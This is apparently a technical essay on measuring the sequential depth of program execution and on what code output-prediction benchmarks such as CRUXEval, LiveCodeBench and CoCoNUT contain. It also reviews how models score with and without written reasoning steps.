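Updates such as `x = 3*x + 1` can be grouped, as sums can. Doing `3*x + 1` and then `5*x + 2` gives `15*x + 7`, which has the same form and again needs only two numbers to describe it. Updates that multiply by constants and add constants are called affine maps. With several variables, an affine map may also add multiples of the variables to each other, and a small table of numbers describes it. Combining neighbouring maps in pairs can therefore collapse a loop of affine updates, even if every pass uses different constants.

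This idea applies to any loop, because each pass turns an old state into a new one, and such transformations can always be combined in any grouping. According to Microsoft's *symbolic execution* page, combining them saves time only if the summary of a block of steps is small and applying it is quicker than running the block. Affine maps meet both conditions, but the update `x*x + 1` does not, because applying it twice gives x⁴ + 2x² + 2 and each further pass doubles the highest power. After twenty passes, the highest power is above a million.

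Data-processing systems have the same difficulty with custom loops. Raychev, Musuvathi and Mytkowicz (2016) report in *Parallelizing User-Defined Aggregations using Symbolic Execution* that these systems parallelise counting and finding a maximum, but not arbitrary aggregation code. The paper's solution is to run a block of the loop on a symbol that stands for the unknown starting value, so that the system can summarise the block before the earlier blocks finish.

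**Small state spaces.** A summary can also be a table. In the function `f`, which repeats `x = (x * x + 1) % 101`, the variable has only 101 possible values, so a table with 101 entries can record where one pass takes each value. Looking up every entry in the table itself gives a new table for two passes, and repeating this gives tables for four passes, then eight. A thousand passes take about ten rounds, so `f` is shallow, even though its critical path grows with every pass and no one has a formula for its result.

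The small range of `x` also forces its values to repeat, which is how the billion passes of `f(3, 10**9)` reduced to 21. Skipping ahead by whole cycles is valid only if every pass applies the same update. A loop that reads a new list entry on each pass can return to an earlier state and then continue differently.

**Closed forms.** A closed form computes the result directly from the number of passes, as the formula for n = 15 above does. Whether one exists can depend on small details. The `+ 1` in `f` keeps the passes from combining into a single power of `x`. Without it, the update would be `x = (x * x) % 101`, and k passes would raise `x` to the power 2^k, modulo 101. Since 101 is prime, only the remainder of the exponent after division by 100 would matter (for `x` other than zero). For a billion passes that remainder is 76, so the answer would be x^76 modulo 101.

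### A loop with 1,002 passes

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built mainly from programming-contest solutions. It prints the core of one, a solution to the problem abc310_e, along with its outputs. The version below does the same calculation with two fewer variables. The analysis of its depth is derived from the code and does not come from the paper.

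```python
ans, cnt0, cnt1 = 0, 0, 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        cnt0, cnt1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        cnt0, cnt1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans = ans + cnt1
print(ans)
```

The NAND of two bits is 0 if both are 1, and otherwise it is 1. The program takes a string of zeros and ones and counts the substrings that give 1 when their bits are combined from left to right with NAND. After each character, `cnt0` and `cnt1` hold the numbers of substrings ending there that give 0 and 1. For the short input 00110, `ans` is 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9 after the five characters. The long input is 01 repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the program prints 251502.

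We count only additions, not copies or character comparisons. Each pass does two additions, for a total of 2,004. The critical path consists of the first calculation of `cnt1` followed by all 1,002 updates of `ans`, or 1,003 additions. But `ans` is an ordinary sum, so once its terms are known, they can be added in pairs in ten rounds. The chain through `cnt0` and `cnt1` grows by one addition for every two characters and reaches 501. Adding the ten rounds to this chain lowers the bound to about 511.

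The updates of the counts are affine. Writing a, b and s for the old values of `cnt0`, `cnt1` and `ans`, the characters have these effects:

- A 0 changes (a, b, s) to (1, a + b, s + a + b).
- A 1 changes (a, b, s) to (b, a + 1, s + a + 1).
- The pair 01 therefore changes (a, b, s) to (a + b, 2, s + a + b + 2).
- Two such pairs change it to (a + b + 2, 2, s + 2a + 2b + 6).

Twelve numbers are enough to describe the result of combining any number of characters. Combining neighbours reduces the 1,002 maps to 501, then 251, and so on, reaching a single map after ten rounds. Each round involves a multiplication and two successive additions, so about 30 elementary operations happen one after another. This works for every string of 1,002 characters, not only the repetitive one.

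It matters that the summary includes all three variables. A custom aggregation can be split up when some merging operation recovers the overall result from the results of the parts. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) study this condition in *Homomorphism Calculus for User-Defined Aggregations*. The value of `ans` alone fails it, because the strings 1 and 00 both give 1, but putting a 0 in front gives 2 for 01 and 3 for 000. Someone who tried to merge only the printed outputs would wrongly conclude that the loop has to run in order.

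On the repetitive input, `ans` also has a closed form. `ans` and both counts start at zero. The first pair adds 2 to `ans` and leaves the counts at 0 and 2. The second adds 4 and leaves them at 2 and 2. Before the k-th pair, `cnt0` and `cnt1` sum to 2(k − 1), so that pair adds 2k to `ans`. After 501 pairs, `ans` is 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 501) = 501 × 502 = 251,502, which matches the printed output.

Chen and colleagues also ask for the variables midway through the run, after 501 passes. The formula also works here. The first 250 pairs give 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the next 0 adds 500, giving the printed value of 63,250.

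| Method for the long input | Successive additions and multiplications |
|---|---|
| Critical path of the loop as written | 1,003 |
| Adding the terms of `ans` in pairs | about 511 |
| Combining the affine maps in pairs | about 30 |
| Calculating 501 × 502 | 2 |

The last row includes computing 501 + 1 but not checking that the whole string alternates. That check takes one round of comparisons and about ten more rounds to combine the results.

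The figure of 30 can be reduced further, even for arbitrary strings. Every substring ending at the current character gives either 0 or 1, so after i characters the two counts add up to i. When the i-th character is a 0, the counts become 1 and i − 1 regardless of what came before. Two ones in a row increase each count by 1. The counts at any position thus depend only on the position of the last 0 and the number of ones since then, so they can be computed independently for each position and the results added up. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can do this, so the problem of predicting the program's output is in TC0. Chen and colleagues found that even the strongest model they tested did worse on longer inputs than on shorter ones (77% against 93%), but this item shows that a longer input need not require more sequential computation.

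### Why only upper bounds are practical

Each row of the table is a valid upper bound, found by noticing something that the dependency graph doesn't show. The procedure includes no way to check whether there is more to notice.

Finding the minimum would require searching all possible circuits. With only 10 inputs and 20 two-input gates, there are about 10^75 ways to choose and connect the gates (including many duplicates), and a circuit qualifies only if its output matches the program's on every input. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that finding the minimum for a neural network is likely intractable.

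A better search method can't be expected to find the minimum depth efficiently for every program. A program that always returns the same value has a minimum depth of zero, so finding the minimum includes recognising such programs. For a program that evaluates a logical formula, checking whether it always returns `False` means checking whether any assignment of the variables makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

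Proving that a program needs many rounds requires ruling out every possible method that uses fewer. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) gives the same reason why P ≠ NP is so hard to prove. Such proofs are no longer as remote as they seemed. OpenAI proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication that Aaronson hadn't expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. But each of the new results concerns one famous problem, and there can still be a wide gap between the proved lower bound and the best known method. For the permanent, Aaronson explains, the proved lower bound on circuit size is less than exponential, while the best known circuits have a size of about 2^n. Nobody has a routine method for finding a useful lower bound on the depth of a Python function with a thousand passes.

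An upper bound, by contrast, only needs an example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a neural network as it is, count a sum of n numbers as log₂ n rounds, and add up the rounds along the longest path. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, this gives at most 11,662 successive operations in one forward pass at the maximum text length. Comparing this number with the 1,003 above doesn't show that the model can run the loop, because both numbers are upper bounds and the network's operations are arranged in fixed layers that may be of no use for the loop.

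A designer can therefore report the smallest upper bound found on the run's depth and list the shortcuts tried. If the bound stays close to the number of passes after a serious search for shortcuts, that is evidence of depth, though weaker than a proof.

### What other measures of complexity count

Most studies of output prediction measure quantities that are easier to compute than the length of the critical path, and each of these quantities can be large even when the critical path is short.

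| Measure | What it counts | Example with a large value and small depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Statements in the source text | A thousand unrelated assignments |
| Trace length | Executed lines, bytecode operations or loop passes | Adding up a long list |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Independent routes through the source code | A hundred `if` tests on the same input |
| Decisions met | Conditions evaluated during the run | Counting the even numbers in a long list |
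| Peak state size | The most data held at any one moment | Squaring every entry of a long list |
| Cumulative state load | Data held, added up over all steps | Adding up a long list that stays in memory |

Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity are static, meaning they don't depend on the input. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) uses logical lines, which leave out comments and formatting. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of possible jumps between blocks of code, minus the number of blocks, plus 2. In `f`, the loop test can lead to the loop body or to the return statement, and the body leads back to the test. These three jumps and three blocks give a complexity of 2, whether `k` is five or a billion.

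Trace length depends on the unit counted. One pass of `f` executes a single line in its body, but that line compiles to about eight bytecode operations, depending on the version of Python. Chen and colleagues count bytecode operations for Python and regions of source code for C++, and they analyse the two separately because the numbers aren't comparable. A trace can also leave out work done inside library calls. `sum(xs)` is one call however long the list is, and *CodeGlance* (2026) notes that execution hidden inside such calls still contributes to a program's difficulty.

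The number of decisions met comes from *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), which counts each loop's iterator and each part of a compound condition every time the run reaches it. A loop containing `if (x > 5) and (y < 3)` has three decisions per pass, so two passes make six. In the short Python functions the paper tested, the count ranged from zero to 613. This count is closer to what a person tracing the code would have to do, but it ignores whether one decision depends on another. For example, when a program counts the even numbers in a list, all the decisions can be made at once because each number can be checked separately.

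Peak state size and cumulative state load measure how much there is to remember. Chen and colleagues define the load as the size of the program's reachable data, summed over all recorded steps. A list of 1,000 numbers that stays in memory for 1,000 steps contributes about a million, even if the program only adds the numbers up. In their Python data, log load correlated at 0.93 with log trace length and 0.92 with log peak state size, so the three are hard to separate statistically.

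Static and dynamic measures can give very different results for the same programs. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares programs translated by a language model with programs generated at random. One of its measures, DepDegree, counts dependencies between variables in the source code. It comes closest to the dependency graph, but it doesn't measure the longest chain or account for how many times a loop runs.

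| Median per program | Translated | Randomly generated |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 106 | 794 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 9 | 100 |
| DepDegree | 48 | about 6,000 |
| Trace length | 180 | 190 |
| Executed assignments | 62 | 86 |

The random programs' source code looks much more complex, but their runs are barely longer, largely because most of their deeply nested code never executes. Neither set of numbers measures how many of the executed assignments depend on each other.

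These measures can also rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose we replace the 101 in `f` with the prime number 1,000,000,007 and run the loop 1,002 times. A table of all states would now need a billion entries, the values typically don't repeat for tens of thousands of passes, and the `+ 1` still rules out the closed form, so the best upper bound from these shortcuts is proportional to the number of passes. The loop in abc310_e also runs 1,002 times on the long input, but it has more lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 3 instead of 2, twice as many decisions, more bytecode operations per pass, and a string of 1,002 characters to store. Every measure in the first table above rates it at least as complex as the modified `f`, even though its answer can be computed as 501 × 502.

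## What the common output-prediction benchmarks contain

CRUXEval (Gu, Rozière et al., 2024) is the best-known output-prediction benchmark. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the resulting output. Later benchmarks reused its task and sometimes its filters.

### CRUXEval's source and filters

A language model wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues gave Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, the name of a method from Python's standard library, such as `str.zfill`, which pads a string with zeros. They asked it for a function that uses the method and for five test inputs. They used 69 methods in all, 47 for strings, 11 for dictionaries and 11 for lists, and put two handwritten examples in each prompt. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 pairs of inputs and outputs. The 800 items are a random sample of those that passed these filters:

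- The code has 75 to 300 characters and uses all of its arguments.
- It does no floating-point arithmetic, true division or exponentiation.
- Every other operation on whole numbers involves at least one number no larger than 3, and every operation on strings or lists involves at least one argument of length 3 or less.
- The run finishes within 2 seconds and raises no uncaught error.
- The function imports nothing, has no side effects and always gives the same output for the same input.

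Gu and colleagues kept the items short because they wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes, and they didn't want to test arithmetic.

As a side effect, the rule about small numbers excludes the function `f` used in the earlier sections, because the first pass of `f(3, 5)` computes `10 % 101`, where both numbers are above 3. CRUXEval can therefore contain hardly any repeated squaring with a remainder, which is one of the few simple updates that resist the usual shortcuts when the modulus is large.

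The filters still allow some long chains. The function `steps` from the previous section passes every filter. It has about 120 characters, every operation involves a 1, 2 or 3, and `steps(27)` runs its loop 111 times. It also finishes within the two-second time limit, since Python can execute millions of bytecode operations in that time. If such loops are rare in CRUXEval, it is probably because Code Llama seldom writes one when the prompt asks for a function that uses a string or list method.

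Gu and colleagues plot the number of steps in each run, where a step is roughly one bytecode operation. They leave out one outlier with 3,175 steps. One pass of `f` takes about 11 operations, including those that run the loop, so even this outlier is only as long as about 290 passes.

Two other papers give a rough idea of how much happens in a typical item. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) used a language model to insert print statements at useful points in each program. CRUXEval items received an average of 3.2 and at most 7. The number depends on that model's choices, and the paper dropped samples with more than ten printed lines. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), a model trained on execution traces could jump up to ten lines ahead whenever it was confident. This took 35% as many predictions as going line by line. It was less accurate than going line by line, but still clearly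 more accurate than predicting the output directly.

### Two items worked by hand

None of these numbers is the length of a critical path, but Gu and colleagues print some of their items, so we can apply the procedure from the previous section to those. The first item is below.

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The call `rstrip("a")` removes any a's from the end of a string. The input `"xxxxaaee"` ends in e, so the first call removes nothing. The second call removes the two e's, and the answer is `"xxxxaa"`. The second call needs the result of the first, so the critical path has length 2, counting each call as one operation.

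Longer strings wouldn't make the problem deeper. A character is removed exactly when everything from that character to the end is a run of e's followed by a run of a's (either run may be empty), and this check can run at every position at the same time. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, the result of making the two calls in the opposite order. The item therefore does test whether a model follows the order of steps, but it has only two steps.

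The second item has a loop. It appears here with shorter variable names.

```python
def f(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        xs.append(xs[i])
    return xs
```

The input is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, so `i` takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1. A negative index counts from the end of the list, and the list grows on every pass, so pass k copies the entry at position 2k − 1, with positions counted from zero.

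| Pass | Position copied | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | Original list |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Original list |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Pass 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Pass 3 |

The function returns `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. The longest chain of copies runs through passes 1, 3 and 4, so its length is 3. The list's changing length doesn't add to the chain, because it is known in advance for every pass, like a loop counter.

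Here too, a longer input adds little depth. If we measure positions backwards from just past the end of the finished list, each copy comes from twice as far back, so the longest chain grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. A list of 1,001 numbers needs 1,000 passes, but its longest chain has 10 copies. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, which would be correct if the list didn't grow and the passes were independent of each other.

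Two items are enough to illustrate the method but not to characterize the benchmark, especially since Gu and colleagues chose them as examples. The second may not be typical of what Code Llama writes, because the same function with the same input is also one of the handwritten examples in the prompts it was given. A proper audit would use a script to compute the critical path of all 800 runs, then search a random sample by hand for shortcuts. If a sample of 100 items contained no deep ones, the share of deep items in the benchmark would probably be below about 3%.

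### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same filters to code by human programmers. It tests several programming skills, and its code execution task is output prediction. Jain and colleagues began with about 2,000 correct solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming contest website. Many of the solutions had nested loops, complicated arithmetic or very long runs.

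LiveCodeBench kept programs of 100 to 500 characters, adopted CRUXEval's arithmetic limits and 2-second time limit, and added a cap of roughly 1,000 bytecode operations. After manual inspection and a limit of six samples per problem, 479 samples from 85 problems remained.

The cap limits the length of the critical path, at least if a library call counts as one operation. A thousand bytecode operations are enough for about 90 passes of `f` but not for `steps(27)`, which needs about 2,000.

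But the programs that such filters remove aren't necessarily deep. Jain and colleagues show two that they rejected. One finds all the prime numbers up to about a million and then looks for pairs of primes that add up to n. The input is n = 2, for which the answer is an empty list. Nearly all of the very long trace is irrelevant to this answer, because one only needs to know that the program marks 1 as not prime before the search for primes begins, and that the search never changes this mark.

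The other rejected program adds up the squares of certain numbers from 1 to 37. A number counts if the digits of its square can be cut into pieces that add up to the number itself. For example, 36² is 1296, and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. Jain and colleagues removed this program because it multiplies large numbers. It could test all 37 numbers at once, because no test depends on another, and then add up the squares that count.

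### Benchmarks built from exercises and real projects

*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced REval, a benchmark built from HumanEval and ClassEval. HumanEval consists of 164 handwritten programming exercises with solutions and tests, and ClassEval contains similar exercises for whole classes, such as a small management system. In REval, a model must predict whether a given line runs, what value a variable has after it, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. The output questions are existing tests with the expected results hidden. Programmers write such tests to catch faulty code, so there's no reason to expect inputs that lead to long chains of computation. *StepCodeReasoner* counted 3.5 print points per REval item, about as many as for CRUXEval.

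CoCoNUT, by Beger and Dutta (2025), also uses HumanEval, but it requires the model to list the numbers of all executed lines in order, so strictly speaking it tests tracing rather than output prediction. The function bodies have 1 to 28 lines. Beger and Dutta removed runs whose traces exceed 1,024 tokens, which left 1,083 of about 1,250. They added 620 traces of programs that use recursion, parallel processing or object-oriented features.

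Of these benchmarks, only CoCoNUT reports results by trace length in lines. The stronger models of the time did much worse once traces reached about 25 lines, and hardly any model produced a correct trace beyond 40 lines. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced every test correctly for 47% of the HumanEval tasks.

These traces can still be shallow. In Beger and Dutta's printed example, a loop looks for the first suffix of `'xyz'` that reads the same backwards, and the trace has 11 lines. However, the program could test `'xyz'`, `'yz'` and `'z'` at the same time, and once we know that the third test is the first to succeed, we can write the whole trace as a repeating pattern.

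Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *CodeSense* from real software instead of exercises. They ran the tests of 744 projects in Python, C and Java and recorded the values at each statement. The functions range from 3 to 516 lines, and the longer ones may require deeper computation, but only 476 of the 4,483 samples are about the input or output of a whole function. Another 2,591 are about blocks of code, many very short, and 1,030 are about a single statement.

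The models did poorly on even the shortest blocks. On blocks of one C statement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were right less than 30% of the time, and no model reached 50% on single Python statements. Roy and colleagues found that arithmetic and calls to library functions were especially difficult. A single statement has almost no sequential depth (unless it calls a function that does a lot of work), so a low score on an output-prediction benchmark doesn't show that its items are deep.

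WoC covers the widest range of programs. *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues) introduces it. It has 1,160 problems in eight categories, as does the benchmark in *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025), and appears to be the same set under a new name. Several categories have little to do with long program runs. For example, in 200 problems the model must predict how C++ code behaves under different compiler settings, and in 150 it must judge whether a formal proof is valid.

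The category that looks most relevant contains 150 time-consuming algorithms, including sorting, searching, linear algebra, random simulations and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). Lyu and colleagues recorded the processor time for these algorithms. Slow algorithms are not necessarily sequential. Sorting has well-known fast parallel methods, and a program that tries every round trip can try them all at once.

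The scores for this category are also hard to interpret, because sorting answers get partial credit for a roughly correct order and numerical answers are graded by relative error. Without written steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35% and the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29%. On the competition programs, where only exact answers count, they scored 82% and 28%.

| Benchmark | Source of the programs | Items | Limits | Reported size |
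|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | Code Llama 34B | 800 | 75–300 characters, small numbers, 2 seconds | 3–13 lines, longest run 3,175 steps |
| LiveCodeBench (code execution) | LeetCode solutions by people | 479 | 100–500 characters, small numbers, 2 seconds, about 1,000 bytecode operations | Runs below the cap |
| REval | HumanEval and ClassEval | 3,152 | No questions about complex objects | 408 tokens per program on average |
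| CodeSense | 744 software projects | 4,483 | Must fit the model's context, simple data types only | 3–516 lines per function |
| CoCoNUT | HumanEval, LeetCode and Rosetta Code | 1,703 | 1,024 tokens per HumanEval trace | Results for traces below 5 to above 40 lines |
| WoC | Existing benchmarks, public code and handwritten programs | 1,160 | 30 seconds for faulty programs | Processor time for slow algorithms |

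The sizes in the last column use different units, and none of them is a critical-path length. LiveCodeBench's cap comes closest because it is an upper bound on that length.

### CRUXEval scores from 2024 to 2026

When CRUXEval came out in January 2024, the best model was GPT-4. It predicted 63.4% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote out its steps first. Code Llama 34B, which had written the benchmark's functions, scored 41.1% and 46.0%, respectively.

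Chen, Bucur and colleagues describe an experiment from the development of Code World Model, a Meta model trained to predict what programs do step by step. Adding Python execution traces to the training data of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version raised its score from 44.6% to 73.9%. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% for the finished model.

By early 2026, models had little room left to improve. Spiess and colleagues measured 99.12% for GPT-5.2, 99.10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96.78% for the small GPT-5 Nano. These scores cover 684 of the 800 programs, because the study needed programs with at least ten alternative inputs. GPT-5.2 got six of the 684 wrong. They left the three models at their default settings, so it isn't clear which of GPT-4's two scores is the right comparison.

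Coding agents have scored higher, but their scores don't measure prediction because an agent can run the code. *Codoku* (2026) reports that an agent based on the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, of which 800 ask for an output and 800 ask for an input.

The earlier errors partly show what made the items difficult. Even with written steps, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on 54 of the output predictions. Gu and colleagues examined 22 problems where it also failed every attempt to predict an input. They judged most of these to be simple, with only two requiring counting to about 30 and another two requiring the simulation of several steps. For Code World Model, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the failures.

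One of the problems that did require simulation is a loop that makes three passes over a list of six numbers. The first pass swaps all three mirror-image pairs, the second only the inner two, and the third only the innermost. The outermost pair is therefore swapped once, the middle pair twice and the innermost three times, and a pair ends up reversed only if its number of swaps is odd. GPT-4 gave the list in reverse order, which is the state after the first pass. This problem was among the hardest for GPT-4, but its longest sequential chain is three swaps, and the odd-or-even rule gives the answer without working through them.

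### What a saturated benchmark can still show

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that their scores no longer distinguish them. CRUXEval is saturated for frontier models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by 0.02 percentage points, while a single item changes the score by more than 0.1. The models also make so few errors that CRUXEval could not show how accuracy depends on trace length even if it contained enough long runs.

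The set is still useful for weaker models. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested models of about 7 billion parameters on 200 of the items without letting them write out steps. DeepSeek-Coder scored 45.5%, CodeLlama 36.5% and Llama 2 17.5%. These differences are large enough to be informative, although some low scores have trivial causes. The paper also tested two versions of a half-billion-parameter model, and one wrote a placeholder instead of an answer on 98.8% of the items. The set can also show whether a change in training helps, as it did for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model.

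For a frontier model, CRUXEval now works best as a basic check. A model that does badly on it has trouble with Python's string methods, the answer format or very short chains of steps, and evaluators should find out which before testing longer programs. The original items also provide a baseline for altered versions. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, GPT-5.2 dropped to about 80% while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, a difference that the original scores did not show.

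A score of 99% is good evidence that a model can predict the output of short, simple functions on the original inputs. It would be evidence of long sequential computation only if many items required it, and the filters, step counts and printed examples all suggest that few do.

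## Choosing whether the model may write out its steps

GPT-4's two CRUXEval scores, one for direct answers and one for answers with written steps, come from the same 800 items but measure different abilities. To answer `f(3, 5)` directly, a model has to compute all five iterations of the loop within the forward pass that produces the "5", so the limits on constant-depth computation apply. If it first writes 10, 0, 1, 2, 5, each value takes only one iteration. The depth limits then no longer constrain the model, and the test measures whether it can do many small steps in a row without a mistake.

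When a model may write out its steps, a shallow item can look like a deep one. Adding a thousand numbers needs only ten parallel rounds, but a model will typically write a thousand running totals, much as it would write a thousand values of `x` for the version of `f` with the large modulus. One error in either list makes the final answer wrong.

A direct answer tests depth only if the answer is short, because the model can read the tokens it has already produced. The CRUXEval item that copies list entries outputs `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`, where the last four entries are the results of the four passes, in order. Pass 4 needs the result of pass 3, which the model has already written as part of its answer by then. The loop from abc310_e, by contrast, prints only 251502, and the model has to get the leading digits right in its first token.

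### Code World Model on CRUXEval

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) tested Code World Model on CRUXEval's output questions in four ways. It also tested an earlier version of the model, from before the reinforcement learning stage that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics and programming tasks.

| Condition | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, ordinary prompt with examples | 67.8% | 66.6% |
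| Direct answer, trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace, line by line | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Free written reasoning | 83.3% | 94.3% |

In a full trace, the model writes each executed line and the values of the local variables, with an ellipsis for values that haven't changed. The second row uses the same format but makes the model give the return value without writing the steps before it.

Writing out steps adds 21 to 28 points to the final model's score, even though CRUXEval's runs are short. Free reasoning scores higher than the strict trace, but it uses more than twice as many tokens (an average of 1,164, compared with 497). It also lets the model recount a string or reconsider an answer, which the trace format doesn't allow.

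Reinforcement learning raised the score for free reasoning by 11 points and left the other three scores almost unchanged. The first row gives no evidence that the model could compute more in a forward pass, although someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it had become much better at working out what code does.

Scores can also depend on whether a model writes out steps because a prompt asks for them or because it was trained to. The same team asked models whether each of 230 small Python programs ever stops. Half of them do, so always answering "it stops" would score 50%. Code World Model scored 37% when answering directly, 55% when a prompt asked for steps, and 94% in the reasoning mode it had learned through reinforcement learning.

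### Keeping only the current state

A written trace grows with every step, and a long trace takes a lot of compute and is hard to search. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* introduced Execution Tuning, a training method, and compared three kinds of scratchpad, the text in which a model keeps its intermediate results. The first records every variable after every line, the second records only the variables that change, and the third, the dynamic scratchpad, keeps only the current state. With the dynamic scratchpad, the model receives the program and the current state, predicts the next state, and then starts again from that prediction.

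Without the history, the state has to contain everything the program needs to continue. In a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')`, for example, the value `'a'` doesn't show whether the loop is on its first or third pass, so the researchers added a counter for the loop's position.

A version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was trained for each method. On CRUXEval, the direct version scored 49.3%, the full scratchpad 78.7%, the changes-only scratchpad 79.7% and the dynamic scratchpad 73.3%. The dynamic version did worse than the other two scratchpads mainly because it had to count characters in strings from the beginning at every step, while the others showed which character had been used last.

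The dynamic scratchpad's advantage appeared on longer runs. One test used the function `steps` from earlier, with nine inputs between 1 and 4,000. The direct version and the full scratchpad each got four right, the changes-only scratchpad got five, and the dynamic scratchpad got eight. The direct version's four correct answers were all for inputs up to 18. The values for such small numbers are widely published, so these answers are weak evidence that the model ran the loop internally.

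The dynamic scratchpad also got eight of nine right on a program that simulates a four-bit binary counter, and the longest of these runs took 14,055 correct predictions in a row. That is impressively reliable, but it doesn't demonstrate sequential depth, because a four-bit counter has only 16 states and its state after any number of increments follows from the remainder when that number is divided by 16.

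Reliability per step explains some of these scores. On CRUXEval, the dynamic version predicted the next state perfectly 96.3% of the time when given a correct one, and its runs averaged 8.3 lines. If errors were independent, the chance of a correct run would be about 0.963^8.3, or 73%, which matches the measured score. The match is partly luck, because the same calculation for a version that worked in bytecode operations gives 63%, while its measured score was 73.5%. One error rate also can't apply to all programs, because at 96.3% per line a run of 14,055 lines would almost never succeed. The counter's lines must be far easier for the model than CRUXEval's string methods.

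### Does direct accuracy fall with depth?

If depth limits matter in practice, accuracy without written steps should fall as items get deeper, while accuracy with written steps holds up. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this using five benchmarks and three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and HumanEval tests code writing.

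For direct answers, Kurtulush instructed the models to reply at once and cut them off after 32 tokens (64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval). When the models could write out their steps, the limit was 2,048 tokens. Writing steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks, but by at most 5 points on the multiple-choice tests.

The more informative comparison is within a benchmark. Kurtulush sorted GSM8K's problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution and MATH's by an estimate based on the number of equations. These are the percentages for the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B:

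| Number of steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

The pattern is what the depth account predicts. It also doesn't look like simple recall of published answers, because the gap stayed at 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Some of the cells are tiny, though. Only 14 GSM8K problems have seven or more steps, so the 7.1% is one correct answer. (A similar breakdown for HumanEval can't be right as printed. Its direct scores average about 16%, while the main results give 62.2% for the same model.)

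The paper's weakness is its labels. It measures serial depth by counting steps, so six independent multiplications have a serial depth of six. It also classifies GSM8K as P-complete, although GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps.

A theorem from Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) motivates the study. Unlike the TC0 results, it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. It shows that a transformer with L layers can't apply L given functions one after another if the prompt is long enough. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, Kurtulush calculated that the required number of tokens is a number with more than 10^34 digits. The benchmarks' prompts have a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Kurtulush acknowledges this and treats the theorem only as motivation.

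Kurtulush also assigned each benchmark a type of computation, such as composing functions or following pointers, and asked another language model to label 964 individual items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.293, below the target of 0.7. The two sets of labels agreed on 96% of GSM8K items but on only 4.3% of HumanEval items and 1.5% of ARC items. This low agreement undermines comparisons between benchmarks, including the reported correlation of 0.66 between a benchmark's depth class and its gain from written steps. It affects the table above less, because the table doesn't use those labels.

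The study is decent evidence that direct answers get worse as solutions need more steps, and that writing out the steps largely removes the problem. But it can't show that sequential depth is the cause. None of its benchmarks is an output-prediction test, where one could measure critical paths instead of counting steps.

### Needing written tokens is not the same as needing depth

A model might need to write out its steps because it can't take in enough of the input at once, so a large gap between the two conditions is not necessarily a sign of sequential computation.

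In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of a transformer to analyse how many tokens it needs to write as the input grows. In this model, information from before any point in the text can reach the part after it only through a fixed-size summary, made without knowledge of what follows, or through lookups of a fixed number of earlier tokens.

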